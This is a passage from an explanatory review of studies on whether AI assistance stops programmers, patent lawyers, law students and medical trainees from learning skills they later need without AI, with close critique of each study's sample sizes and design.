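The use of saved time may explain why AI assistance reduced learning for the programmers studying Trio but not, overall, for the German students. A student who pasted in an answer could use the time saved to start another lesson, and knew that each extra correct answer would earn a euro. The programmers had the same two tasks however fast they worked, and got no reward for learning.

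In both sets of experiments, AI helped beginners more if they already knew something about programming. A week after Kazemitabaar and colleagues' course, the half of the children who had done better on an initial test of programming concepts scored 86 percent at writing code if they had trained with Codex and 63 percent if they hadn't. The weaker half scored 34 percent with Codex training and 36 percent without it. Lehmann and colleagues found a similar pattern, and also found that students with ChatGPT tended to overestimate how much they had learned.

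Lehmann and colleagues also report a clear loss, but their study looked at ordinary homework and was not an experiment. They compared code submitted by 113 graduate students in the Netherlands with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Students whose earlier answers had resembled ChatGPT's got lower marks on later questions. The estimate that Lehmann and colleagues consider more reliable uses ChatGPT's outages as a source of chance variation. Taken literally, it implies that ten fully copied answers would lower every later mark by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to believe when the average mark was 0.95. The later questions were also homework, and students could have used ChatGPT for them, so the marks don't measure unassisted performance.

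### Contestants who must eventually work without AI

None of these studies lasted more than five weeks, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users solve puzzles by writing programs, which the site tests automatically. Nothing stops them from practising with AI, but some go on to two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams and the International Olympiad in Informatics for school pupils. Both contests ban AI in their qualifying rounds and in their finals, which are supervised.

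Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao infers it from three practice habits: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per solved problem, and making fewer quick retries after a failure. People who write their own code often fail, spot the bug and resubmit within minutes. Pasted AI code is more likely to pass first time, but if it fails, the person may struggle to repair something they didn't write. Yao combines the three habits into a single score, the *AI-prompt signature*.

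The signature isn't simply a measure of skill. A good programmer might also pass first time, but before AI tools arrived, higher-rated users had slightly weaker signatures than lower-rated ones. The signature also can't distinguish delegation from tutoring use, because either can lead to a correct first attempt.

Yao's model of the learners starts with an equation for unassisted skill, z:

z = L(e, a)

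Let e be the learner's own effort and a the amount of AI use. Yao assumes that effort builds skill, that AI increases the skill gained from each unit of effort, and that L(0, a) = 0, meaning that no amount of AI builds skill without effort. A simple formula for skill, z, with these properties is z = e × (1 + a). A learner with e = 2 and a = 0.5 reaches a skill of 3, compared with 2 for the same effort without AI. A learner who uses AI but makes no effort ends up with 0, though the two AI users' practice records might look alike.

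Effort has a cost, κ. The AI-free contest offers a prize worth V to anyone whose skill reaches a threshold, z̄. Learners make the effort if it is worth it on average:

V × Pr(z ≥ z̄) − κ > 0

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and practising properly takes effort equivalent to 30. Someone with a 40 percent chance of qualifying gains 10 on average by practising, but someone with a 20 percent chance loses 10 and so, in the model, lets the AI do the work. An AI-free contest therefore gives weaker learners little reason to practise, unless they value the skill for its own sake, which the equation does not include.

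Yao derives three predictions from the model. First, the signature should become more common everywhere after AI arrives. Second, on the open site, a strong signature should go with slower progress, except among people who have qualified for the AI-free contests. Third, among recent entrants who reached those contests, people whose practice shifted further towards the signature should do better, because the qualifying rounds have already removed those who only delegate.

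The signature did become more common. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by 6 percentage points more among users who joined after June 2021, when GitHub's AI coding tool Copilot appeared, than among those who joined before 2019. But AI may not be the reason. Established users didn't change suddenly when ChatGPT came out. The difference between the groups was also largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to help, and absent on the easiest.

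The second prediction also roughly held. Among users who didn't appear in the elite contests, a signature one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller. The average gain was about 300 points. Ratings are relative, so these users fell behind others but didn't necessarily get worse. Among elite contestants, there was no clear link. The contrast was largest among the newest users, as Yao expected, but it is statistically fragile and could nearly disappear depending on who dropped out of the sample. Users whose own practice had shifted most towards the signature didn't gain less than others, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a shift to delegation was slowing them down.

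The third result rests on only 67 recent entrants who reached the ICPC. Those whose practice had shifted one standard deviation further towards the signature were in teams that solved about 0.16 more problems, compared with an average of 4.8. A contrast this large with earlier entrants would occur by chance between 3 and 18 percent of the time, depending on how Yao accounts for teammates sharing a score.

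Yao has little evidence about who passes the qualifying rounds, because there is no record of people who entered and failed, and many of the other Codeforces users may never have tried. Elite contestants had slightly weaker signatures on average, by about 0.2 SD. This would fit with the qualifying rounds removing people who delegate, but stronger programmers already tended to have weaker signatures before AI. Elite contestants also have coaches and teammates, which might weaken the link between their practice habits and their progress. Yao acknowledges that the screening is an inference, and that an AI-free stage may reveal skill without building it.

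Testing students' skill is still useful, because records of their practice don't show it. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where about 70 computing teachers compared their experiences. One had given 700 students an open-ended final project and marked their written explanations and videos instead of their code. Around half the class met or exceeded the usual standard, but more students than before failed the course's in-person tests. The teacher didn't suspect cheating, and thought the students had "deluded themselves into thinking they were learning". This is one teacher's account, with no comparison group, but the problem might have gone unnoticed without the in-person tests.

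### Which skills matter when agents write the code

The quiz in Shen and Tamkin's study tested whether programmers could read code, understand the ideas behind it and find its faults, which people need to do to check an AI agent's work. It didn't ask them to write code. If they had only failed to learn Trio's syntax, the loss would have mattered little, because agents can now write, run and correct whole programs, and someone who needs Trio may never have to write a line of it.

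Agents can also do much of the debugging. An agent that runs its own code will usually notice a warning about a missing "await" and fix it. Faults that produce no warning are harder to catch. For example, a payroll program that can't find an employee's record might skip that person and finish without an error, so the employee doesn't get paid. To prevent this, a person has to specify in advance what the program should do when a record is missing. Otherwise, someone has to read or test the code and know that skipping the employee is wrong.

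Security flaws often go unnoticed in the same way. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which people who had AI help wrote less secure code and felt more confident about it. The review recommends teaching students judgement and verification.

The evidence on reading code is mixed. It was the skill with the smallest gap in the Trio quiz. However, *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that programmers who changed existing code with Copilot performed better without a matching gain in understanding. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said they found and fixed bugs about as often with AI as without it. They also said that with AI they stepped through code with a debugger (a tool that runs a program line by line) less often and lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often, so they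 may be learning less from each bug they fix.

None of the experiments tested whether people who delegate coding become worse at specifying programs. They might improve, since they get more practice at it. But children in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' course got little such practice, breaking a problem into parts for Codex in only 13 percent of the writing tasks. Another teacher at the workshop made students do this by assigning a commercial system too big for them to build alone. The AI models handled two linked problems badly, so students had to divide up the work before delegating it. The teacher realised during the discussion that the course had really been teaching students to break problems down. Better models may not need the work divided, and the teacher would then have to find another way to make students practise this skill.

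It is also unclear whether people can learn to judge large programs if they have never debugged small ones. When the teacher with 700 students eventually looked at the code behind their projects, she saw at once that it was poor and didn't meet the specification. She doubted that her teaching assistants could have seen this without a lot of training.

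## Patent lawyers and law students

Junior lawyers, like those teaching assistants, have to learn to find faults in documents that AI may have written. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) randomly chose about two thirds of 133 US patent lawyers to receive an AI drafting tool for three months. Lawyers with the tool wrote better drafts. All the lawyers then checked a faulty draft without AI. Among experienced lawyers, those who had used the tool did better than those who hadn't, but among junior lawyers the tool made no difference on average. In a separate experiment at the University of Minnesota, law students who had used AI on an early task did better on a later task without AI.

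### Three months with a drafting tool

A patent application describes an invention and contains *claims*, the sentences that define what the patent will protect. If a lawyer writes in a claim that a bicycle lamp must be fixed to the handlebars, a rival may be free to sell the same lamp fixed to a helmet. Patent lawyers call words such as "must" and "essential" patent profanity, because they can narrow the protection unnecessarily. Lawyers usually need years of supervised practice to write claims that a court would uphold.

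*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the trial, reports that the researchers invited 24 law firms that regularly handle Google's patents and that 11 took part. The researchers randomly assigned lawyers within each firm. In all, 90 lawyers got InFlow, an unreleased writing assistant from Google Labs, while the other 43 kept using ordinary legal software and got InFlow after the trial. InFlow could rewrite a selected passage, insert new text, comment on a draft as an editor, expert or reader would, and search a document for inconsistencies. Lawyers could delegate work to it or use it much like a tutor.

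For the drafting tasks, lawyers received an inventor's notes and drawings and wrote a description and five to seven dependent claims (narrower claims that add details to a main one). For the checking task, they marked corrections on an AI-generated draft full of errors, then listed five to ten of its strengths and weaknesses.

| Task | Who could use AI | People who finished (without tool / with tool) | Advantage of the AI group |
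|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, day 10 | AI group only | 35 / 70 | 0.34 SD |
| Drafting, day 90 | AI group only | 31 / 67 | 0.38 SD |
| Checking, day 90 | Nobody | 29 / 62 | 0.32 SD |

Nordqvist's *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (2026) gives the same drafting figures as Park. The 0.32 figure for checking comes from a newsletter, The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), but it fits the results for senior and junior lawyers below.

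Six attorneys from another firm graded the work without knowing who had used AI, with two grading each piece. They gave scores from 1 to 5 for enforceability, accuracy, completeness, clarity and "strategic ambiguity" (wording claims as broadly as the patent office's rules allow). Pairs of graders agreed only moderately (their scores had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement), so each lawyer's score depended partly on who graded the work.

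Marks of this kind may also favour text that merely sounds polished. The Signal describes a trial with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Italy, in which ChatGPT raised marks for a business case by 0.86 points on a five-point scale. Training in causal reasoning made students' ideas more varied but slightly lowered their marks. If the patent graders also favoured polish, the drafting gains are overstated. This problem is less likely to affect the checking result, since nobody was supposed to have AI for that task.

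The tool's benefit hardly changed between day 10 and day 90. The researchers' preregistered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), was to test whether lawyers with AI would improve faster than those without it. The drafting scores show little sign of this, though the second drafting task was harder and Google updated the tool several times during the trial.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, reports that Google conducted the study and paid its direct costs, and that David Autor's six co-authors are Google employees. Autor, an MIT economist, has a Google fellowship. An independent replication would be useful, though a company trying to promote its tool would be unlikely to report that junior staff gained no skill from it.

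### How the average hides the juniors

The overall advantage of 0.32 SD without AI is larger than the pooled gain in the student experiments described earlier, but it came mainly from seniors, whom the researchers defined as lawyers with at least seven years' experience. Seniors made up 67 of the 91 people who finished the checking task, and those who had used the tool scored 0.45 SD higher than those who hadn't. Juniors scored about the same, on average, whether or not they had used it.

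Seniors made up 74 percent of the group. If the tool had no effect on the average junior, the expected overall figure would be 0.74 × 0.45 + 0.26 × 0 = 0.33, which is very close to the actual 0.32.

The juniors' average may also hide a split in their scores. *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a Google Research post by Autor and his co-author Tanya Rodchenko, reports that juniors with the tool had more strong scores and more low ones. Suppose ten juniors without AI all score 60 out of 100. Of ten juniors with AI, five study its suggestions and score 75, while five accept whatever it writes and score 45. Both groups average 60, so a firm that looked only at averages would conclude that the tool didn't matter, even though half of the AI users learned more than they would have without it and half learned less.

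In the real trial, 17 juniors with the tool and 7 without it finished the checking task. Seven people are far too few to measure a spread well. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation in a group that small could be anywhere from about two thirds to more than twice the measured one. The disagreement between graders also adds noise. The split is worth looking for in a larger trial, but it could easily be chance.

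As in Turkey, the comparison is with people who worked without AI, so both groups of juniors may have become better at checking patents, or neither may have. The registered plan included checking tasks at the start and the end, which would have helped to settle this, but the trial had only one, at the end. On average, the juniors with AI showed no sign of never-skilling at checking. Some of the low scorers may well be examples of it, but nobody knows how they would have scored without the tool.

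### Did experience make the difference?

David Autor told Lichtenberg that AI seems to be "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". Juniors improved their drafts more than seniors did while using the tool, but when they later worked without it, only the seniors benefited from having used it. Autor's explanation is that people need "foundational mental models" before they can learn from AI. A senior who sees InFlow reword a claim may notice that the new version also covers the helmet lamp, and remember the technique, while a junior may notice only that the sentence reads well.

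This is plausible, and it fits the earlier point that a finished answer leaves a beginner nothing to attempt, even though step-by-step guidance usually helps beginners most. But the trial is too small to be strong evidence for it.

A rough calculation from the groups of 17 and 7 juniors gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 SD either side of their result. The tool could have helped juniors as much as it helped seniors, or harmed them by the same amount, and still have produced an average difference near zero. If it truly raised juniors' scores by 0.45 SD, a trial of this size would miss the effect about five times out of six. The seniors' sample was much larger, but their result is still uncertain by roughly 0.5 SD either way, although adjusting for differences between firms might narrow that. Chance could easily produce the gap between the seniors' gain of 0.45 SD and the juniors'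 result of about zero, so the gap is weak evidence that the tool affects the two groups differently.

The researchers had hoped for more people, and Autor's registered plan allowed for up to 350 lawyers. The plan also made the AI group twice the size of the comparison group, partly because of "Google product user acquisition goals". This is one reason the comparison group had so few juniors. About a third of each group dropped out before the checking task. The dropout rates were almost equal, so they don't obviously favour either group, but the people who left may have differed from those who stayed.

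The seven-year cutoff is another weak point. It follows industry practice, on the advice of Google's own lawyers, but the public registration lists only "junior and expert" associates, with no number of years. The researchers balanced the groups around each firm's median experience rather than the seven-year cutoff, so the juniors with and without the tool may be less alike than the groups as a whole. With only seven people on one side, one or two unusually good lawyers would change the result.

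Even if the difference is real, experience may not have caused it directly. Seniors may have asked InFlow to criticise their drafts, while juniors asked it for text. Juniors may also have relied on it more. The Signal reports OpenAI figures in which early-career employees, six months after adopting AI, sent 13 more messages a week than executives did. This is only weak evidence, because those employees weren't patent lawyers and a message may ask for an explanation rather than a draft.

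Practice without InFlow could also matter. According to Park, the researchers chose the checking task because it resembles the judgement that senior lawyers normally exercise without AI. If InFlow saved seniors time on drafting and they spent it reviewing colleagues' work, they would have had extra practice at the skill the researchers tested. Juniors who saved the same time may have been given another draft to write.

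The seniors may instead have learned which mistakes AI-written text tends to contain, which is a narrower skill than better judgement. The faulty draft in the test came from an AI system, and the lawyers with InFlow had spent three months reading AI-written text. Seniors would be better placed to learn this skill, since someone has to recognise a mistake before noticing that AI often makes it. The skill would be useful in a firm where AI writes most drafts, but it might not help much with a draft by a human colleague.

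Cheating is a less likely explanation, because it would be odd if only the seniors had cheated. Still, the registered plan gave lawyers a week to do their tasks and had them report their own time, so the ban on AI may have depended partly on their honesty. Lawyers who had grown used to InFlow would have been the most tempted to break the ban.

If the benefit depends on prior expertise, a lawyer with six years' experience should gain more than one in their first year, and the juniors with high scores should mostly be the more experienced ones. If it depends on how people use the tool, juniors who asked for criticism should do well whatever their experience. Seventeen people are too few to tell which explanation is right. A better test would give a few hundred juniors the same tool and randomly assign half of them to write their own draft before asking it for comments.

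### Checking skill and drafting skill

AI users were better at checking without AI, but the trial didn't test whether they were better or worse at drafting without it, because the AI group had the tool in both drafting tasks. The 0.38 SD for drafting was measured with AI available and the 0.32 SD for checking without it, so comparing them doesn't show which skill improved more.

The final task tested checking rather than drafting, so it can't show whether the seniors kept any of their drafting gain without the tool, as The Signal implies by calling their advantage "retained". Some of that gain came from the tool itself, not from improved skill. A junior who drafted much better with InFlow but checked no better without it may have learned a lot about drafting, or nothing.

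The patent trial did not test juniors on drafting without the AI tool. In the Turkish exam, by contrast, pupils had to do alone what the chatbot had done for them. This is a serious gap because drafting is the work that the tool took over. If three months of AI assistance stopped juniors from learning a skill, that skill would most likely be drafting.

The checking result bears on whether people can learn to judge work they haven't learned to do, which is the question the computing teacher's story raised. The juniors without InFlow spent three months drafting in the traditional way. If that is the best way to learn to spot faults, they should have done better at the checking task than the juniors with InFlow, and there was no sign that they did. But there were only seven of them, and three months is a small part of the years that patent lawyers need to learn their work. None of these lawyers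 was a complete beginner either. A junior in 2025 could have had six years' experience, about half of it from before ChatGPT existed.

Checking is arguably a more important skill to test than drafting by hand. Nordqvist notes that, under the US patent office's 2024 guidance, lawyers who file AI-assisted documents have the same duty to check them as before. Juniors who can't tell when a well-written claim protects the wrong thing would also cause a firm more trouble than juniors who draft slowly by hand.

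### Law students in Minnesota

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* reports a randomised trial in which about 100 second- and third-year law students at the University of Minnesota gained something from AI, which suggests that people don't need years of experience to learn from it. Four of the law school's professors, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, ran the trial. Midwest Frontier AI, a site that reviewed the study's design, dates the paper to 5 April 2026. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* presents it as evidence on whether AI will improve lawyers' work or erode the reasoning skills central to the profession.

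Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that students did four tasks, including writing a memo that drew together the law from a package of legal materials and answering multiple-choice questions. Students who had AI for the early work did better later, when they had to reason without it.

According to Law360, Schwarcz's explanation is that AI helped students understand the legal framework and the statutes and cases that governed the problem. This makes sense because a student who misreads a key case will reason badly about everything that depends on it, and an AI system that explains the case correctly removes the error before the student relies on it.

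But the memos could also explain this result. Students who wrote with AI presumably had better memos than the other students. If they could still look at those memos during the later task, their scores would rise even if they understood the law no better. Taking the memos away would rule out this explanation.

Students may also have retained knowledge without gaining much skill. Schwarcz's explanation implies that the later task covered the same area of law as the memo. Someone who learns from AI how a set of cases fits together can reason better about those cases but still be unable to work out alone how the next set fits together. A better test of never-skilling would use new cases on a different subject, with no AI and no notes. The Middlebury experiment had a similar limit.

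This might be why the students gained from AI and the junior patent lawyers apparently did not. Facts and legal rules are easy to pick up from a good explanation. Seeing that a claim is too narrow takes judgement, which people tend to build over many cases. Chance is a simpler explanation, since the juniors' result is too uncertain to really conflict with the students' gain.

Law360 also reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60 percent. That figure appears to include work that students did with AI, so it probably reflects mostly assisted performance and is not a reliable measure of the later gain.

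Revising a memo with AI would take some of the same judgement as the patent lawyers' checking task, because the writer has to decide whether each proposed change is an improvement. An AI system might change "the court may consider" to "the court must consider" because it sounds more confident, even though the change misstates the rule. A student who didn't understand the rule when writing the first draft is unlikely to notice the error. Revising with AI could therefore make a weak student's memo smoother without making it more accurate, and could make a good memo worse.

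Schwarcz is optimistic about lawyers in general. In the American Arbitration Association's interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, he argues that their training for courtrooms and depositions (formal questioning of witnesses before a trial) is close to what people need to use AI well, including asking it about counterarguments. Second- and third-year students have already had at least a year of legal training, so their results could fit a milder version of Autor's idea, in which people need some grounding in a field before AI can teach them more, but a year or two may be enough. First-year students would be the obvious group to test next.

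## Medical trainees

Unlike the Minnesota law students, many medical trainees start using AI as complete beginners, and medical schools have little evidence to guide them. Tsim and colleagues reported in August 2026 that there was still no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) looked for studies of doctors' unassisted performance after exposure to AI and included only one, on experienced doctors.

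Hardly anyone has checked whether trainees learn well with AI, so this doesn't mean that they do. Direct evidence would come from training one group with AI and a similar group without it for the months or years the skill normally takes to develop, then testing both without AI after a delay.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 SD, such a study would need about 175 people in each group, and many medical schools don't admit 350 students in two years. It would also need trainees who avoided AI. In a survey that Tsim and colleagues cite, 85.5 percent of graduate medical trainees already used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research, though 97.1 percent had received no formal teaching about AI.

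### One patient and two ways to write the list

For now, concern about trainees rests mostly on a mechanism that Ke and colleagues propose, which an example can illustrate. Suppose a 46-year-old woman with a blood clot in her lungs comes to the emergency department with chest pain and breathlessness that began yesterday. She doesn't mention that she flew home from Singapore four days ago or that her left calf is sore, because neither seems relevant to her.

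A trainee working alone has to think of the possible diagnoses. The patient's symptoms could mean a heart attack, pneumonia, a collapsed lung, a clot or a pulled muscle, and each possibility suggests a question. The trainee asks whether the pain gets worse when the patient breathes in (it does), whether she has a fever (she doesn't) and, with a clot in mind, whether she has travelled recently. She has, which makes a clot more likely, so the trainee examines her legs.

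A trainee who starts with the AI types in the patient's age and symptoms. The AI lists ten possible conditions and suggests asking about travel and checking her legs. The trainee does both, and the patient gets the same scan she would have had without the AI, possibly a few minutes sooner.

| Step | AI answers first | AI answers second |
|---|---|---|
| Recall possible causes | Skipped | Done alone |
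| Choose questions that separate them | Mostly skipped, since the AI suggests them | Done alone |
| Question and examine the patient | Done | Done |
| Rank the causes | Skipped, unless the trainee disagrees with the AI | Done alone |
| Judge how sure to be | Easy to skip | Done alone, then revised |
| Find out what one had missed | Impossible, with no earlier list to compare | Done when the AI's list appears |

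Ke and colleagues' three processes correspond to different rows of this table. Without the recall and the ranking, the trainee gets no practice connecting a long flight with a clot, and may never form the illness script that would bring clots to mind next time. Ke and colleagues call this competency acquisition failure.

The calibration deficit arises because trainees have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's. Suppose a trainee lists possible diagnoses for each of 200 patients before seeing the AI's list, and the two disagree about the most likely diagnosis in 40 cases. The AI is right in 30 of these, the trainee in 6 and neither in 4. The trainee now has good reason to defer to the AI in most disagreements, and can look for what the 6 cases where only they were right had in common. A trainee who always sees the AI's list first can still notice when the AI was wrong, but cannot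 know whether their own judgement would have been better.

The third process, metacognitive erosion, concerns the feeling of being stuck. A trainee who has spent two minutes failing to think of a fourth cause knows that they are near the limit of their knowledge and should ask for help, but they seldom get that warning when they read an AI's fluent list of ten causes.

Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, fear that a resident could become "highly proficient at verifying an answer without learning how to generate one". In diagnosis, a trainee who can't generate answers may not be able to verify them well either. The trainee can check whether each condition on a list fits the patient, but has to think of the right condition to notice that it is missing.

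Greengrass also raises the possibility that AI prompts change how doctors approach a problem as well as what they know. A doctor used to step-by-step prompts may keep working one step at a time when the prompts are gone, instead of planning ahead.

A trainee can list five conditions in two minutes before the AI answers. That delay would rarely matter to this patient, but it could matter a great deal to one whose heart had stopped.

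### Handing over too much, or never taking the task back

Ke and colleagues' account is about whole groups of students at a given stage of training. Tsim and colleagues argue that the harm depends on the task and on what the individual trainee already knows. They sort tasks into four kinds:

- Substitute: the trainee knows too little to contribute, so the AI does the task.
- Aid: the trainee knows part of what the task requires and does the reasoning with the AI's support.
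- Complement: the trainee knows enough to direct the AI and check its work.
- Non-Negotiable: the trainee does the task with a human expert and no AI.

This gives them two routes to never-skilling. One is to treat an Aid task as a Substitute task. A third-year student who could name four causes of the woman's chest pain, which is enough knowledge to practise with, instead asks the AI for the whole list because that is easier or because the AI's list seems likely to be better.

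The other route starts when a first-year student who can't name any of the causes sensibly lets the AI write the list. After two years of lectures and patients, the student could make a decent attempt but still asks the AI out of habit. Tsim and colleagues describe this as a task that stays in the Substitute zone when it should have moved out of it.

The third-year student needs to get better at judging what they can already do, while the student who never took the task back needs someone to check from time to time whether they are ready to try it. A general warning against relying too much on AI might not get through to the second student, who did nothing wrong at the start. Tsim and colleagues add that leaving a task with the AI may do no harm, which again raises the question of which skills are essential.

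Their scheme depends heavily on trainees knowing how much they know, and medical students are bad at this. In one study they cite, 80 teams of students worked through simulated patient cases. Teachers rated the students' diagnostic accuracy at 23 to 74 percent, while the students' own confidence ranged from 71 to 86 percent.

It is also unclear how to classify a complete beginner's tasks. Tsim and colleagues treat a first-week student's use of AI to write a list for an unfamiliar illness as a Substitute task. Later they say that a second-year student on the first day of an emergency placement should write the list without AI, under a human expert, for a patient with chest pain, because the student knows so little. Both students lack the knowledge to check the AI's answer, so a teacher could reasonably draw either conclusion about either student. Tsim and colleagues present the two routes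 as hypotheses for others to test, and this ambiguity would make the tests harder to design.

### A fall in detection among experienced doctors

The only study of unassisted skill that Sánchez included took place at four endoscopy centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

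Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, before and after their centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They counted only examinations done without the software. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before the software arrived (795 patients) to 22.4 percent in the three months afterwards (648 patients). This 6-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though the true change could be between about 1.5 and 10.5 points.

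If AI caused the fall, the fall is an example of deskilling, because these doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they had the software. A trainee who has the software from the first day might never reach 22 percent unaided, or might exceed 28 percent.

The study is also weak evidence of deskilling because it compares examinations before and after AI was introduced, and other changes could explain the difference. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the clinics may have been busier. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that once the software arrived, examinations were randomly assigned to use it, so doctors couldn't save it for difficult patients. But patients weren't randomly assigned to the periods before and after its introduction.

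According to the same report, Budzyń and colleagues were surprised that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. They took this to mean that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. Chance could also explain it, because a centre's rate over three months depends partly on luck, and a centre with an unusually high rate will tend to drop back towards its normal level whether or not it adopts AI.

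Even if the fall was real, the doctors might not have lost skill. Three months is a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like after 2,000 examinations. The doctors may have got used to the software's help and looked less carefully on days when it was off, in which case looking more carefully might have restored their old rate at once. A comparison with similar doctors at centres that didn't get the software would have accounted for the changes in patients and workload, but it wouldn't have shown whether the doctors had lost skill or were just looking less carefully. Sánchez classes the finding as a "signal", his term for results from single studies or from designs with this kind of weakness.

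### Trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI

The same sort of software helps trainees while it is running. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes a randomised trial in which trainees with the software had a detection rate 13 percentage points higher than trainees without it. This was a relative increase of 41 percent, so the rates must have been about 45 and 32 percent. Beginners gained the most. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis from October 2026, pools trials of this kind. None of them went on to test how well the trainees who had used the software did without it.

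The study closest to a direct test of never-skilling comes from Kraków, and its results favour AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with detection software and three who had learned without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised examinations in training. The study covered each doctor's first 1,000 examinations without AI after training, or 3,000 patients per group.

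| Unassisted performance after training | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Found at least one sessile lesion (flat and easy to miss) | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Found at least one advanced adenoma | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Typical time spent looking | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

The difference in advanced adenomas could easily be due to chance, and the times are missing for 38 percent of patients. But the doctors trained with AI did clearly better on the first two measures, and no row shows any sign of never-skilling.

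Orzeszko and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 points for the gap in adenoma detection. The interval is narrow because it is based on 6,000 patients, but the study was about how doctors learn and included only six doctors. Detection rates vary a lot between doctors, and ranged from 14 to 36 percent among the gastroenterology trainees in an earlier study the researchers cite. If doctors' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the averages of two groups of three would differ by 5 points or more about one time in five, even if the software had no effect on learning. The researchers also worked from past records and did not randomly assign doctors to train with the software, so a keener trainer or a better trainee in one group could explain the gap.

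The researchers suggest that frequent alerts during training gave doctors the habit of examining the bowel thoroughly. This is plausible. Unlike an AI that writes a diagnosis, detection software only draws a green box around a suspicious spot, and the trainee still has to steer the camera, clean the view and look behind the folds. A box around something the trainee overlooked gives immediate feedback. But a trainee who stops searching and waits for boxes is delegating the search to the software. A detection rate can't show which trainees kept searching and which waited for boxes.

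*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026) reports a trial that followed 13 endoscopists before, during and after a period of using AI software. The trial measured the percentage of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 mm across. Among the seven inexperienced endoscopists, this rose from 31.9 percent before the software to 39.5 percent with it, then fell to 36.3 percent after its removal. The fall was not statistically significant.

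So these seven apparently did no worse alone than before, and may have improved. But inexperienced endoscopists should improve over time anyway, and without a group that practised unaided over the same period, nobody can tell whether 36.3 percent is higher or lower than they would have reached without AI.

### Simulators, dental students and exam questions

Randomised trials are easier to run on simulators than on patients. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* (Che, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 of them, with 546 students, residents and other trainees. Across the ten trials that reported a skills score, trainees taught with AI assistance scored 0.80 SD higher than those taught traditionally (95 percent confidence interval, 0.25 to 1.36). For surgery and other invasive procedures, the advantage was 0.55 SD. For diagnosis and other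 clinical assessment, Che and colleagues found no statistically significant difference and concluded that AI had no advantage.

Che and colleagues report an average of 0.80 over all ten trials but only 0.55 over the procedural trials, so the diagnostic trials must have averaged more than 0.80. The diagnostic result wasn't significant because results varied so much among these trials. It remains unclear whether AI helps trainees learn to diagnose, and Che and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

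The traditional training also varied widely. In one trial, some medical students learned to guide a camera through the airways with AI that labelled each branch on the screen, while others had written instructions and were told only how long they took. In another, residents practised the same procedure for 20 minutes with either AI or an expert at their side. It is much easier for AI training to outperform written instructions than an expert, so an average of the two results is hard to interpret.

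These trials provide little evidence about never-skilling because in most of them, the AI gave feedback on the trainee's work or played a patient for the trainee to question. Under the theory, tutoring of this kind should help. None of the trials used a simulator that did the operation for the trainee. Che and colleagues also didn't require the final test to be unassisted or delayed.

Two trials with dental students, by Kavadella and colleagues (2024) and Huang and colleagues (2025), found large gains. Both were among the 14 experiments that Contractor and Reyes pooled, so both tested students without AI. In Kavadella and colleagues' trial, students researched radiation safety either with ChatGPT or by searching the literature, then sat a knowledge exam. Like the Middlebury result, this result is about learning facts, which is a different skill from reading an X-ray. A systematic review that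 Quinn describes looked at AI that helps dental students find tooth decay on X-rays. It found some improvement in detection but little evidence that students kept it.

Cottingham mentions a report that radiology residents made fewer errors after examining X-rays with AI. This would be evidence against never-skilling only if the researchers counted errors the residents made without AI. Laurah Turner, who leads the AI work at Cincinnati's medical school, told Cottingham that the residents' result and the colonoscopy study can't really be compared, because the specialties, study designs and participants all differ.

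In a trial, Teng and colleagues gave 25 multiple-choice questions about patients to 111 medical students who had not yet started clinical training. Some had no help, some saw correct AI explanations, and some saw explanations that were wrong but sounded authoritative. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) report in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* that the wrong explanations lowered scores and the correct ones didn't raise them. Students who saw the wrong explanations also tended to be confident whether or not their answers were right.

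The trial shows that a bad AI explanation can mislead students while they can see it. Tsim and colleagues count this as direct evidence of mis-skilling, but the students had the AI's help when they answered. To show mis-skilling, the researchers would have to retest the students a week later without AI and see whether they repeated the mistakes.

### What supervisors and schools could do

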